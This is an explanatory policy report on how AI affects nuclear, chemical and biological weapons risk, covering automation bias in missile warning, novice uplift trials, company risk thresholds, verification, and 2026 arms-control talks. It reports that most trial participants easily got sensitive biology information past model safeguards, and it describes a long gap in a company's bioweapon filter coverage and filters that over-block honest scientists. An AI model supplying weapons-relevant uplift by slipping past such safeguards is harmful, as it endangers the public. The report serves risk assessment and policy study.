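Keeping a human in the loop protects against a false alarm only if that person sometimes disagrees with the machine. In the quiet-times example, the warning system gives about 10,000 false alarms for every 99 real ones. If officers reject nine in ten of the false alarms and none of the real ones, 9 per cent of the alarms that reach the leader will be real. If automation bias leads them to reject only one in ten of the false alarms, the figure stays at about 1 per cent.

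Automation bias has already killed people in conventional war. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile crew had about a minute to respond when their system labelled a returning British jet as an incoming missile. They fired and killed both airmen. A nuclear warning crew would have somewhat more time to respond but would be under far greater stress.

Improving the warning system could make this bias worse. With one false alarm every three years, an officer will probably see several in a career and learn to doubt the equipment. If there were a hundredth as many, or one every 270 years or so, most officers would never see one. Yet half of the alarms in quiet times would still be false. Petrov had reason to distrust his system, which was new and which he thought the Soviet Union had rushed into service. An officer whose software had worked perfectly for 20 years would find it much harder to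 tell a president to ignore its alarm. Regular drills with realistic false alarms could help officers stay skeptical.

### Could AI slow the decision down?

AI could also give leaders more time. If software cut the assessment of a long-range attack from ten minutes to six, the president would have 16 minutes to decide instead of 12. But planners could instead use those four minutes to prepare more targets, as commanders did with the time AI saved in Iran.

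Some past false alarms seem easy for software to catch. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into a live computer. Officers took several minutes to establish that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. A program that compared the screens with the raw sensor data could have found the mismatch in seconds. It would not have to make judgments about nuclear strategy, and if it failed, officers could still do the check themselves.

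Language models might be more useful for questioning alarms and plans than for recommending what to do. Officers could ask one to list every harmless explanation for an alarm, or to argue against the option that the commanders prefer. A model's inconsistency makes it a poor source of a single recommendation, but it would do less harm in this role, since several runs might produce several explanations worth checking. But a list of 20 possibilities could also waste the few minutes available, and a leader who wanted to attack could ignore it.

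Developers will struggle to show that any of these tools would work in a real attack. They can measure false alarms over years of peacetime operation. But no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers can train and test the software only on simulated ones. An enemy planning a real attack would also try to disguise it.

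## Does AI make these weapons easier to build, and can inspectors keep up?

AI models can now outscore many experts on hard questions about biology. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the lab work than novices with only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. Advice matters less for nuclear weapons, because building one still requires enriched uranium or plutonium. AI also helps inspectors, but a government can deny them access, and the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors.

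### What a maker needs besides information

People who want to build one of these weapons need materials, equipment, practical skill and enough secrecy to finish before somebody stops them.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium, both scarce and closely guarded | Mostly industrial chemicals, some under trade controls | Toxins, or organisms that can multiply |
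| Equipment | Large, specialised plants | Chemical plant, with protection for the workers | Equipment that medicine and industry also use |
| Hands-on skill | Teams of physicists and engineers | Handling toxic substances without an accident | Keeping organisms alive and effective, and spreading them |
| Secrecy | Hard, because making the material needs big sites or leaves traces | Easier | Easiest, because legitimate work looks much the same |
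| What better information could reduce | Design errors and the number of experts, but not the shortage of material | Trial and error, and the need for trained chemists | Trial and error, and the need for trained biologists |

Small groups have never built a nuclear bomb mainly because nuclear material is scarce, and a chatbot does not change that. AI could matter more to a state that already has the material. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that the last stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories, which outsiders rarely find. They fear that language models could supply some of the expertise that a state would otherwise have to recruit. They also cite Montgomery, a more sceptical scholar, who thinks states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes because weak institutions and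 a lack of practical know-how held back earlier ones. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already so common that most governments will have people who use it well.

Chemical and biological weapons are within reach of smaller groups, but history suggests they are still difficult to build. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own chemical plant. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than it could have, and its attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. A good adviser might have corrected some of the cult's technical mistakes, but not its haste or poor organisation.

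A state can hire the experts that a cult lacks. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on germ weapons. They would have learned little from AI. But if AI let a state do the same work with a few hundred people, there would be fewer potential defectors, and Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from defectors.

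Bajema and Zarka distinguish the ability to make a weapon from the desire to make one. Most people whom AI could help make a weapon do not want to, and AI does not obviously give them that desire. The danger from small groups therefore depends on how many of the few who do want a weapon are held back mainly by a lack of knowledge.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a dangerous task with AI than with other available tools, such as textbooks and search engines. If 20 per cent of people succeed without AI and 30 per cent succeed with it, the uplift is 1.5-fold, or 10 percentage points. These measures can give very different impressions. A rise from one success in 1,000 attempts to four is a fourfold uplift, but only 0.3 percentage points, and 996 attempts still fail. The rise matters far more if thousands of people try than if only a handful do.

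The cheapest way to assess whether AI makes these weapons easier to build is to give a model an exam. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. But an exam can't show whether a novice using the model would know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or have the manual skill for the work.

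Researchers can instead test people, either on computer-based tasks or on harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the dangerous work. Laboratory trials most closely resemble that work, but they take months to run and analyse, and by then developers have released better models.

### Large gains on the computer, small ones at the bench

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long coding or design task, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Those working with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude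 Opus 4.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. About 90 per cent of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards of the time.

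Flaws in the testing may have exaggerated the fourfold difference, but they probably don't account for all of it. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. Everyone knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few people found questions from two of the tests online.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The novices received training only in safety and in how to use a language model. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included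 useless ones.

The five tasks represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main question was how many participants would complete the three central ones. The judges did not know which participants had access to AI.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
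| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Only the last row of the table shows a statistically significant gain, though the middle row comes close. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

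So few people finished that the trial could have missed quite a large effect, so it doesn't show that AI gave no help. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, with ten of 77 people finishing with AI and five of 76 without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in seven.

The two studies' results differ mainly because the first required only correct answers, while the second also required laboratory work. The models gave laboratory participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong genetic sequences and materials. As a result, the AI group ordered its first materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

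Suppose a novice has a 20 per cent chance of producing a sound plan and a 5 per cent chance of carrying it out properly. One attempt in 100 would then succeed. AI that made a sound plan four times as likely would raise this to four in 100. Hong and colleagues' results make a fourfold gain unlikely for a typical laboratory task. So in mid-2025, either the models' plans were too unreliable for laboratory work, or planning was not the main obstacle.

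Newer models have probably weakened the first explanation more than the second. Neither study tested trained biologists or teams with money and time, so both are weak evidence about what AI could do for a state.

There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. In the best-known experiment, in 2022, researchers at a small American drug company used their software to propose toxic molecules. It listed 40,000 in under six hours, and the researchers made none of them. Such a list is of little use to a group that cannot make known poisons, but it might interest a state that wanted an agent its enemies could not detect.

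### How the companies rate their own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. CB-1 is mostly about small groups, and CB-2 is mostly about states and other well-funded teams. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain.

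Anthropic had been more explicit about an earlier model, Mythos 5. It wrote that its judgement on the second threshold was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". OpenAI has used its own "High" rating for biology since July 2025, when it applied the rating to ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

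These ratings do not contradict the laboratory trial, because they mostly concern newer models and Anthropic's first threshold assumes more technical background than most of Hong's participants had. But a rating is a company's opinion, based on tests that stand in for the real task. A company has a commercial reason to rate its model as safe, and may also gain if the model seems formidable. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic's verdict depends heavily on labour-intensive tests, and that the newest automated test for the second threshold dates from May 2026.

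Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that read conversations and block dangerous ones. The company releases each top model in two forms. Fable has strict biology filters and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser filters and is for organisations it has vetted. The newest pair keeps this arrangement (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

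Strict filters also block honest scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The company still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve medicine or weapons.

A week later, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported a worse failure, an 11-month gap in filter coverage that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. The company also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The gap affected contractors and not the general public, but it shows that a filter can work well in tests and still be missing from an important part of a company's operations.

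A user's intent is often unclear even when a filter works. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic blocked the request but acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines. The company said its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models.

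Classifiers also protect only the models that a company runs on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them. A state could train its own model, so classifiers are mainly a defence against small groups.

### A race between hiding and finding

If AI helps states hide nuclear programmes as well as build them, the danger depends on whether detection improves as quickly. Allison and Herzog turned this into a mathematical model. P(t) is a score for the technology that helps a state build a weapon in secret, t years from 2025, and D(t) is a score for the technology that helps others find it. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

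RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The index starts at 20 − 50 = −30, which means the detectors are well ahead. Nobody has measured either starting score. Both are assumptions reflecting the common view that secret programmes are hard to hide today.

P grows smoothly because companies keep improving general-purpose AI whether or not anyone wants a bomb. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at 120, because even perfect advice would not remove the need for materials:

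P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g is higher if AI improves faster. D rises in steps because governments tend to improve inspections only after a crisis. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, inspectors found a large Iraqi nuclear programme they had missed, and the IAEA then drew up an agreement that gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted it. In the model, D rises by 5 points in year 3 and by another 4 in year 7.

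In the slowest scenario, "Limited AI", g is 0.23 and P at first doubles about every three years.

| Year | Hiding, P | Finding, D | RAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 |

The hiders gain the advantage after about 6.3 years. Another formula converts the index into the chance that others detect a secret attempt. Detection is almost certain at −30, but the chance falls to 55 per cent at zero and about 12 per cent at +10, and never drops below 10 per cent. Allison and Herzog then assume an average of one attempt every 20 years and calculate how many would escape detection. The expected number over ten years is 0.17, which means a 16 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt.

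The other scenarios let AI improve faster. Each also has a "moonshot" version, in which governments invest early and D gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. Its last two columns assume that a big lead for the hiders causes up to four times as many states to try.

| Scenario | P first doubles in | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
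|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in detection nearly removes the risk if AI improves slowly and halves it in the middle case. In the fastest case, it hardly helps unless more states are tempted to build a bomb. Under the formula, hiders overtake inspectors after about 13 months with ordinary detection, and early investment delays this only until about month 17. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments facing such rapid progress would gain more from controlling the technology or reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

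They present the model as a way to organise thinking and not as a forecast, which is sensible because its results depend heavily on its assumptions. The jump from 33 to 76 per cent comes entirely from assuming that more states would be tempted, and they say they chose those settings because they seemed plausible, without a precedent. They base the figure of one attempt every 20 years partly on secret programmes that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, a count that leaves out any programme nobody discovered.

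In the model, outsiders also get only one chance to detect each attempt, but a real programme takes years. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, they would have a 41 per cent chance of finding it within five years. However, a state that already has enriched uranium might need much less time.

The advice to invest early is more reliable than the percentages. While P is growing fast, getting a better sensor two years sooner does more good than making the improvement twice as large. The model is of little use for assessing small groups, which cannot enrich uranium and would not be included in its count of states.

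### What AI adds to detection

Software can compare satellite images of the same place and flag a new building or tunnel entrance, or unusual heat from a roof. According to Allison and Herzog, programs that combine ordinary and heat-sensing images show early promise but still struggle to find nuclear sites on their own, because governments disguise them. Chemical and biological laboratories are even harder to find from above, since they may look like any other laboratory.

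Trade records can reveal a weapons programme before anyone builds anything. Intelligence agencies already use software to look for suspicious patterns in shipping, payments and customs data, such as a small firm that orders specialised parts through several countries. False alarms are a problem, as they are in missile warning. If ten shipments in a million belong to a weapons programme, software that catches nine of them but also flags one innocent shipment in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false leads. However, inspectors have far more time than officers who think missiles are on the way. Twenty analysts could check all these leads in a year if each handled about one a week.

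The organisation that runs the nuclear test ban's sensors uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from explosions. It combines data on ground tremors, sound waves in air and water, and traces of radioactive material. This makes a false accusation less likely, but very small or muffled blasts remain hard to identify.

The IAEA's cameras watch nuclear material in declared plants, and most of their pictures show nothing happening. Image-recognition software can pick out the few in which somebody moves a container. The agency is also developing digital models of plants, which could show when a plant's operations don't match its records. These tools save inspectors' time for work that must be done in person, such as taking samples. This use of AI has the firmest basis of any in detection because the agency knows what the pictures should show, but it works only if the host government leaves the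 cameras running.

Small groups rarely show up in any of these ways, though an odd purchase, an accident or a worried acquaintance may expose them. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and AI companies can monitor for dangerous conversations. These checks help only if the group uses a company that does them.

### One treaty with inspectors and one without

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most complete system of checks of any treaty against weapons of mass destruction, and all the great powers belong to it. By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had confirmed that members had destroyed all the chemical stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The OPCW also inspects industrial plants, which it did about 240 times in a normal year before the pandemic.

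The system works less well against a member that lies. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has done so in nearly 30 years. Governments may fear that they would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, or that the other side would demand an inspection in return. Inspectors have also confirmed a banned use of tear gas in Ukraine but could not stop it.

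AI could put more strain on the Chemical Weapons Convention because the treaty's ban is broader than its routine checks. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including new molecules designed with AI, but routine declarations and inspections rely mainly on lists of known chemicals and facilities. A state that made a new chemical weapon would be violating the treaty, but its declarations might still look normal.

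The Biological Weapons Convention has a support office with a handful of staff and no inspectors. The treaty's members tried to agree on inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose American secrets without catching cheats. This argument has some merit, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a weapons maker can destroy the evidence quickly. But without inspections, an honest government also has no good way to show that it is complying.

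In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda. The group's December 2025 session ended without the final report it was meant to adopt, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), by the observer Richard Guthrie. The next session, in February 2026, made modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

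The August session went better, and by its end delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The text would create two new bodies, one to follow developments in science and the other to promote cooperation between members. The remaining disputes included sanctions and trade restrictions, which some members see as barriers to peaceful biology. Only five working days of talks were left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, Tenth Session*.

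Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard some delegates wonder whether a different forum might suit the work better. He thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice because it would cover investigations of alleged attacks, but those investigations would begin only after someone had used a weapon.

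Even if delegates succeed in December, there would still be no inspectors, because the nearly settled section on verification only lists what future discussions might cover. Such discussions would be a real change after two decades in which members could barely discuss the subject. But a working system would still be years away, while AI models improve every few months.

### The American proposal

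In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the earlier negotiations. Responsible Statecraft reported that Russia's presidential spokesman welcomed the offer, even though the two governments were at odds over Ukraine.

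The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* finds little substance in the proposal. It reports that a search of American government websites turned up no official text of the speech, and suggests that the relevant departments may not have backed some of the remarks. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advises the convention's members to spend less effort on analysing the details and more on using the political opening while it lasts.

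AI could help the convention without any new right of inspection. It could compare members' annual reports on their laboratories with scientific papers, job advertisements, satellite images and trade records, and list any discrepancies. About half the members file no report, and software could at least show where information is missing.

A system that everyone trusts would be much harder to build. Developers can train software to recognise a missile truck from thousands of pictures, but they have very few known examples of secret biological programmes, and most of those are decades old. A government accused on the basis of the system's results would ask who chose the data, and American intelligence agencies would be reluctant to say. Even a correct result would only be grounds for an inspection, and the convention has no inspectors. Fluegel's advice therefore makes most sense if members use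 the American interest in AI to start talks on inspections, without expecting software to replace inspectors.

### When inspectors are shut out or ignored

Better detection has limited value if a government refuses to admit inspectors. In Iran, satellites have shown traffic at a tunnel entrance. Software might count the vehicles more reliably, but only inspectors could establish how much uranium is inside.

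A state can also continue a weapons programme after others discover it. Allison and Herzog's list of discovered programmes includes Syria's secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007, and North Korea's revived weapons programme. North Korea's neighbours knew a great deal about its programme, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006 and now has dozens. Detection was good enough in both cases, but the outcomes differed because of what other states were able and willing to do. A great power can also use its veto in the UN Security Council to block action, as with Iran.

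Findings about chemical weapons can still be useful after a veto. In 2017 a joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The other members of the chemical weapons convention then voted to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps did not remove the government, but when it fell in December 2024, inspectors had years of records on what Syria had failed to declare, and the new authorities let them visit suspected sites.

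Small groups cannot veto action against them or close a border to inspectors, as some states can, so police can usually act on a good lead the same day. Getting a lead in time is harder, because a few people in a rented laboratory produce much less evidence than an enrichment plant. A single warning from a supplier or an AI company could be enough to prevent an attack by such a group. For a state programme, better sensors and software will often confirm what other governments already suspect, and those governments must then decide whether to act.

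## What limits can still be agreed and checked?

Governments can still agree to limit things they can observe, such as the number of missile launchers or how ready those launchers are to fire. A missile takes months to build, and satellites can photograph its silo. AI is much harder to limit because anyone with a copy of a program can make another in minutes, and software that plans deliveries for a supermarket can help plan them for an army. Inspectors may also be unable to tell from a drone's appearance whether it can pick its own targets.

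In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) think a ban on all military AI is impractical, but limits on particular uses may be possible. They compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. In the late nineteenth century, a promise to fight without any industrial technology would have been hopeless, because nobody could have said, for instance, whether it allowed troops to travel on civilian railways. But states did agree on rules for particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets and poison gas.

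Most of the experience with checking arms limits comes from nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nuclear arms control has involved more than 50 years of verification and over a dozen agreements that required it. Only two other major arms control agreements since the Second World War have required verification, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe.

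Nuclear inspectors could also rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so a detector could tell them apart. But no instrument can show what a neural network will do in a war. Even if inspectors could read the software, its owner could change it on thousands of weapons after the inspection.

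### When does arms control work?

Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient bans on poison to New START. They conclude that a limit succeeds when states want it and can make it work. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising compared with its military value. States have mostly given up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them.

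A limit is easier to keep if it is clear, armed forces can obey it, each side can see whether the others are obeying, and only a few states have to agree. Whether the agreement is legally binding seems to matter little, and fear of retaliation matters more. Nazi Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas but never used it against powers that could retaliate with gas.

The table applies these conditions to three possible limits.

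| Condition | Cap on warheads | Ban on some autonomous weapons | Rule on AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of what states give up | Modest, if they keep enough to retaliate | High for drones that must work despite jamming | Low for automatic launch, high for help with warning |
| Clear line | Yes, a number | Depends on what "autonomous" means | Clear for launch orders, vague for advice |
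| Armed forces can obey it | Yes, since it applies in peacetime | Doubtful in a war | Yes, unless leaders expect to lose contact with their forces |
| What rivals can see | Launchers from space, warheads by inspection | What the weapon does, but not who chose the target | Almost nothing |
| States that must agree | Two or three | Dozens | Nine |

The warhead cap is the most promising limit, even though the United States and Russia have just let one expire. A new cap is hard to agree because the United States wants it to include China, and China still refuses.

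In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth suggested that states could avoid having to check drones for autonomous software by banning all small armed drones, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. Ukraine has since come to rely on such drones by the million, so few armies would now accept that ban. They would give up less under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but a drone designed to attack vehicles might need only new software to be used against people.

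A rule on AI in nuclear command would be the hardest to check, and Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a rival could observe violations at all. But a ban on automatic launch may need less checking than a warhead cap, because cheating brings less benefit. Hidden warheads could be useful in a war, while a secret automatic launch system cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists, and it could start a war by accident. A government that expected to lose its leaders in a first strike might still want one, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals might each insist that the other keep humans in control. Each could do this without trusting the other's humans, as long as it feared the machines more.

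This argument is weaker for AI that gives warnings and advice. A state would lose useful tools by giving up such AI, and the promises of human control that seven nuclear-armed states have made hardly restrict it.

### What the Shenzhen summit agreed

On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point statement. Three of the points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

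The fourth point repeats Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It adds that the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration sets no date for this dialogue and does not mention limits on arsenals, AI, or the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump separately said he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anybody to comply.

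A day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) listed some modest results that would count as progress. The three leaders could have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use and to hold regular "fail-safe" reviews, in which each state checks its own nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI might create or exploit. The United States and China could have improved their crisis hotlines and begun talks on notifying each other of missile tests. The declaration contains none of these. It promises a dialogue, which was also on the list, though the Initiative had hoped for clear instructions to officials to begin one.

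Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had established a "new paradigm" and that officials would keep coordinating. Trump rated the meeting 12 out of 10. The China specialist Bonnie Glaser gave a more cautious defence in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026). Glaser thinks arms reductions remain unlikely but a dialogue on risks is achievable. It could cover crisis communications, new technologies and each country's suspicions about the others' nuclear testing. China could take part without limiting its arsenal.

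Critics point out that the leaders promised less than their predecessors had. In January 2022, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the 1985 formula and said their goal was a world without nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association says the five have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after the 2022 statement. He contrasts the Shenzhen summit with 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed an agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, called the summit "a historic embarrassment".

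The critics are right that the text commits nobody to much. According to Arms Control Today, Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates, which was a slight hint of movement. But Trump told Fox News that morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, roughly half of its usable stockpile. If Trump described the offer correctly, China still demands deep American cuts and has now said how large they should be.

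An agreement to give advance notice of missile tests would be a good early test of the dialogue. Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China, but those two have none with each other. Neither country would have to give up any weapons, and the United States could use its satellites to check whether China had announced each launch.

### Geneva: 98 states and one veto

Two days after the summit, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention restricts weapons that its members consider especially cruel or indiscriminate, such as lasers designed to blind people permanently. Jurist reports that the members instead told a group of government experts to draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it should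 be legally binding only after it is drafted.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Most governments at the conference thought the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year.

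Russia answered that existing law already covers these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. A month earlier the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. European diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

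The supporters might well have won a vote. If all 98 states belong to the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its members. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates had to continue informally. Stanciuc reports that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The word "instrument" was vague enough for everyone to accept, since supporters can hope it means a treaty and opponents can expect it to mean guidelines.

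Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The experts must now produce a text, which will make it harder for governments to argue only in generalities. However, any member will again be able to block a treaty in 2028.

Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating in another forum, as states did when they banned landmines and cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties, and five of Russia's neighbours have recently left the mine ban. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who thinks it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Requiring consensus gives those states a reason to keep negotiating, but it also lets them limit what the others can agree to.

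### Five other proposals

The other main proposals differ in who would have to act and in how easily anyone could detect cheating.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | What others could check | What cheating would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on AI in nuclear command | Nuclear-armed states | Published policies, but not the software | Software makes the assessment and an officer merely approves it |
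| "Firebreaks" against automated escalation | Armed forces of rival states | How ships and drones behave when they meet | A software update removes the pause |
| Freeze on nuclear forces | United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | Silos, submarines and bombers from space; warheads only by inspection | Extra warheads on existing missiles |
| Controls on releasing AI models | AI companies | Which models are public, and results of outside tests | Weakened filters, or an unrestricted version for a favoured customer |
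| Monitoring of computing power | Governments, AI companies, chip makers and data centres | Chips, electricity use and computer logs | A hidden data centre, or one project split among several |

The proposed treaty on nuclear command comes from the Rome Declaration. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes the July 2026 meeting that produced the declaration. More than 200 people attended, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The declaration's text, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), calls for a ban on the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. A ban on "reckless" use would be difficult to enforce, because every government will consider its own use of AI careful.

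The declaration also calls for states to lower their alert levels, give leaders more time to decide and stop planning to launch on warning. These steps would do more than limits on software to reduce the damage from a false alarm, and rivals could partly check compliance. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on whether governments turn it into rules.

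A firebreak is a point at which automated forces must stop and wait for a human order. Suppose Arvia and Belmark both patrol a strait with armed robot boats. One boat misidentifies a flare as gunfire and shoots, the other shoots back within a second, and both call for help before any officer has looked at a screen. A firebreak might require a boat that comes under fire to withdraw until a person decides what to do. Scharre and Lamberth suggest similar rules for how autonomous ships should act near other vessels and how armed machines should signal that they are about to use more force.

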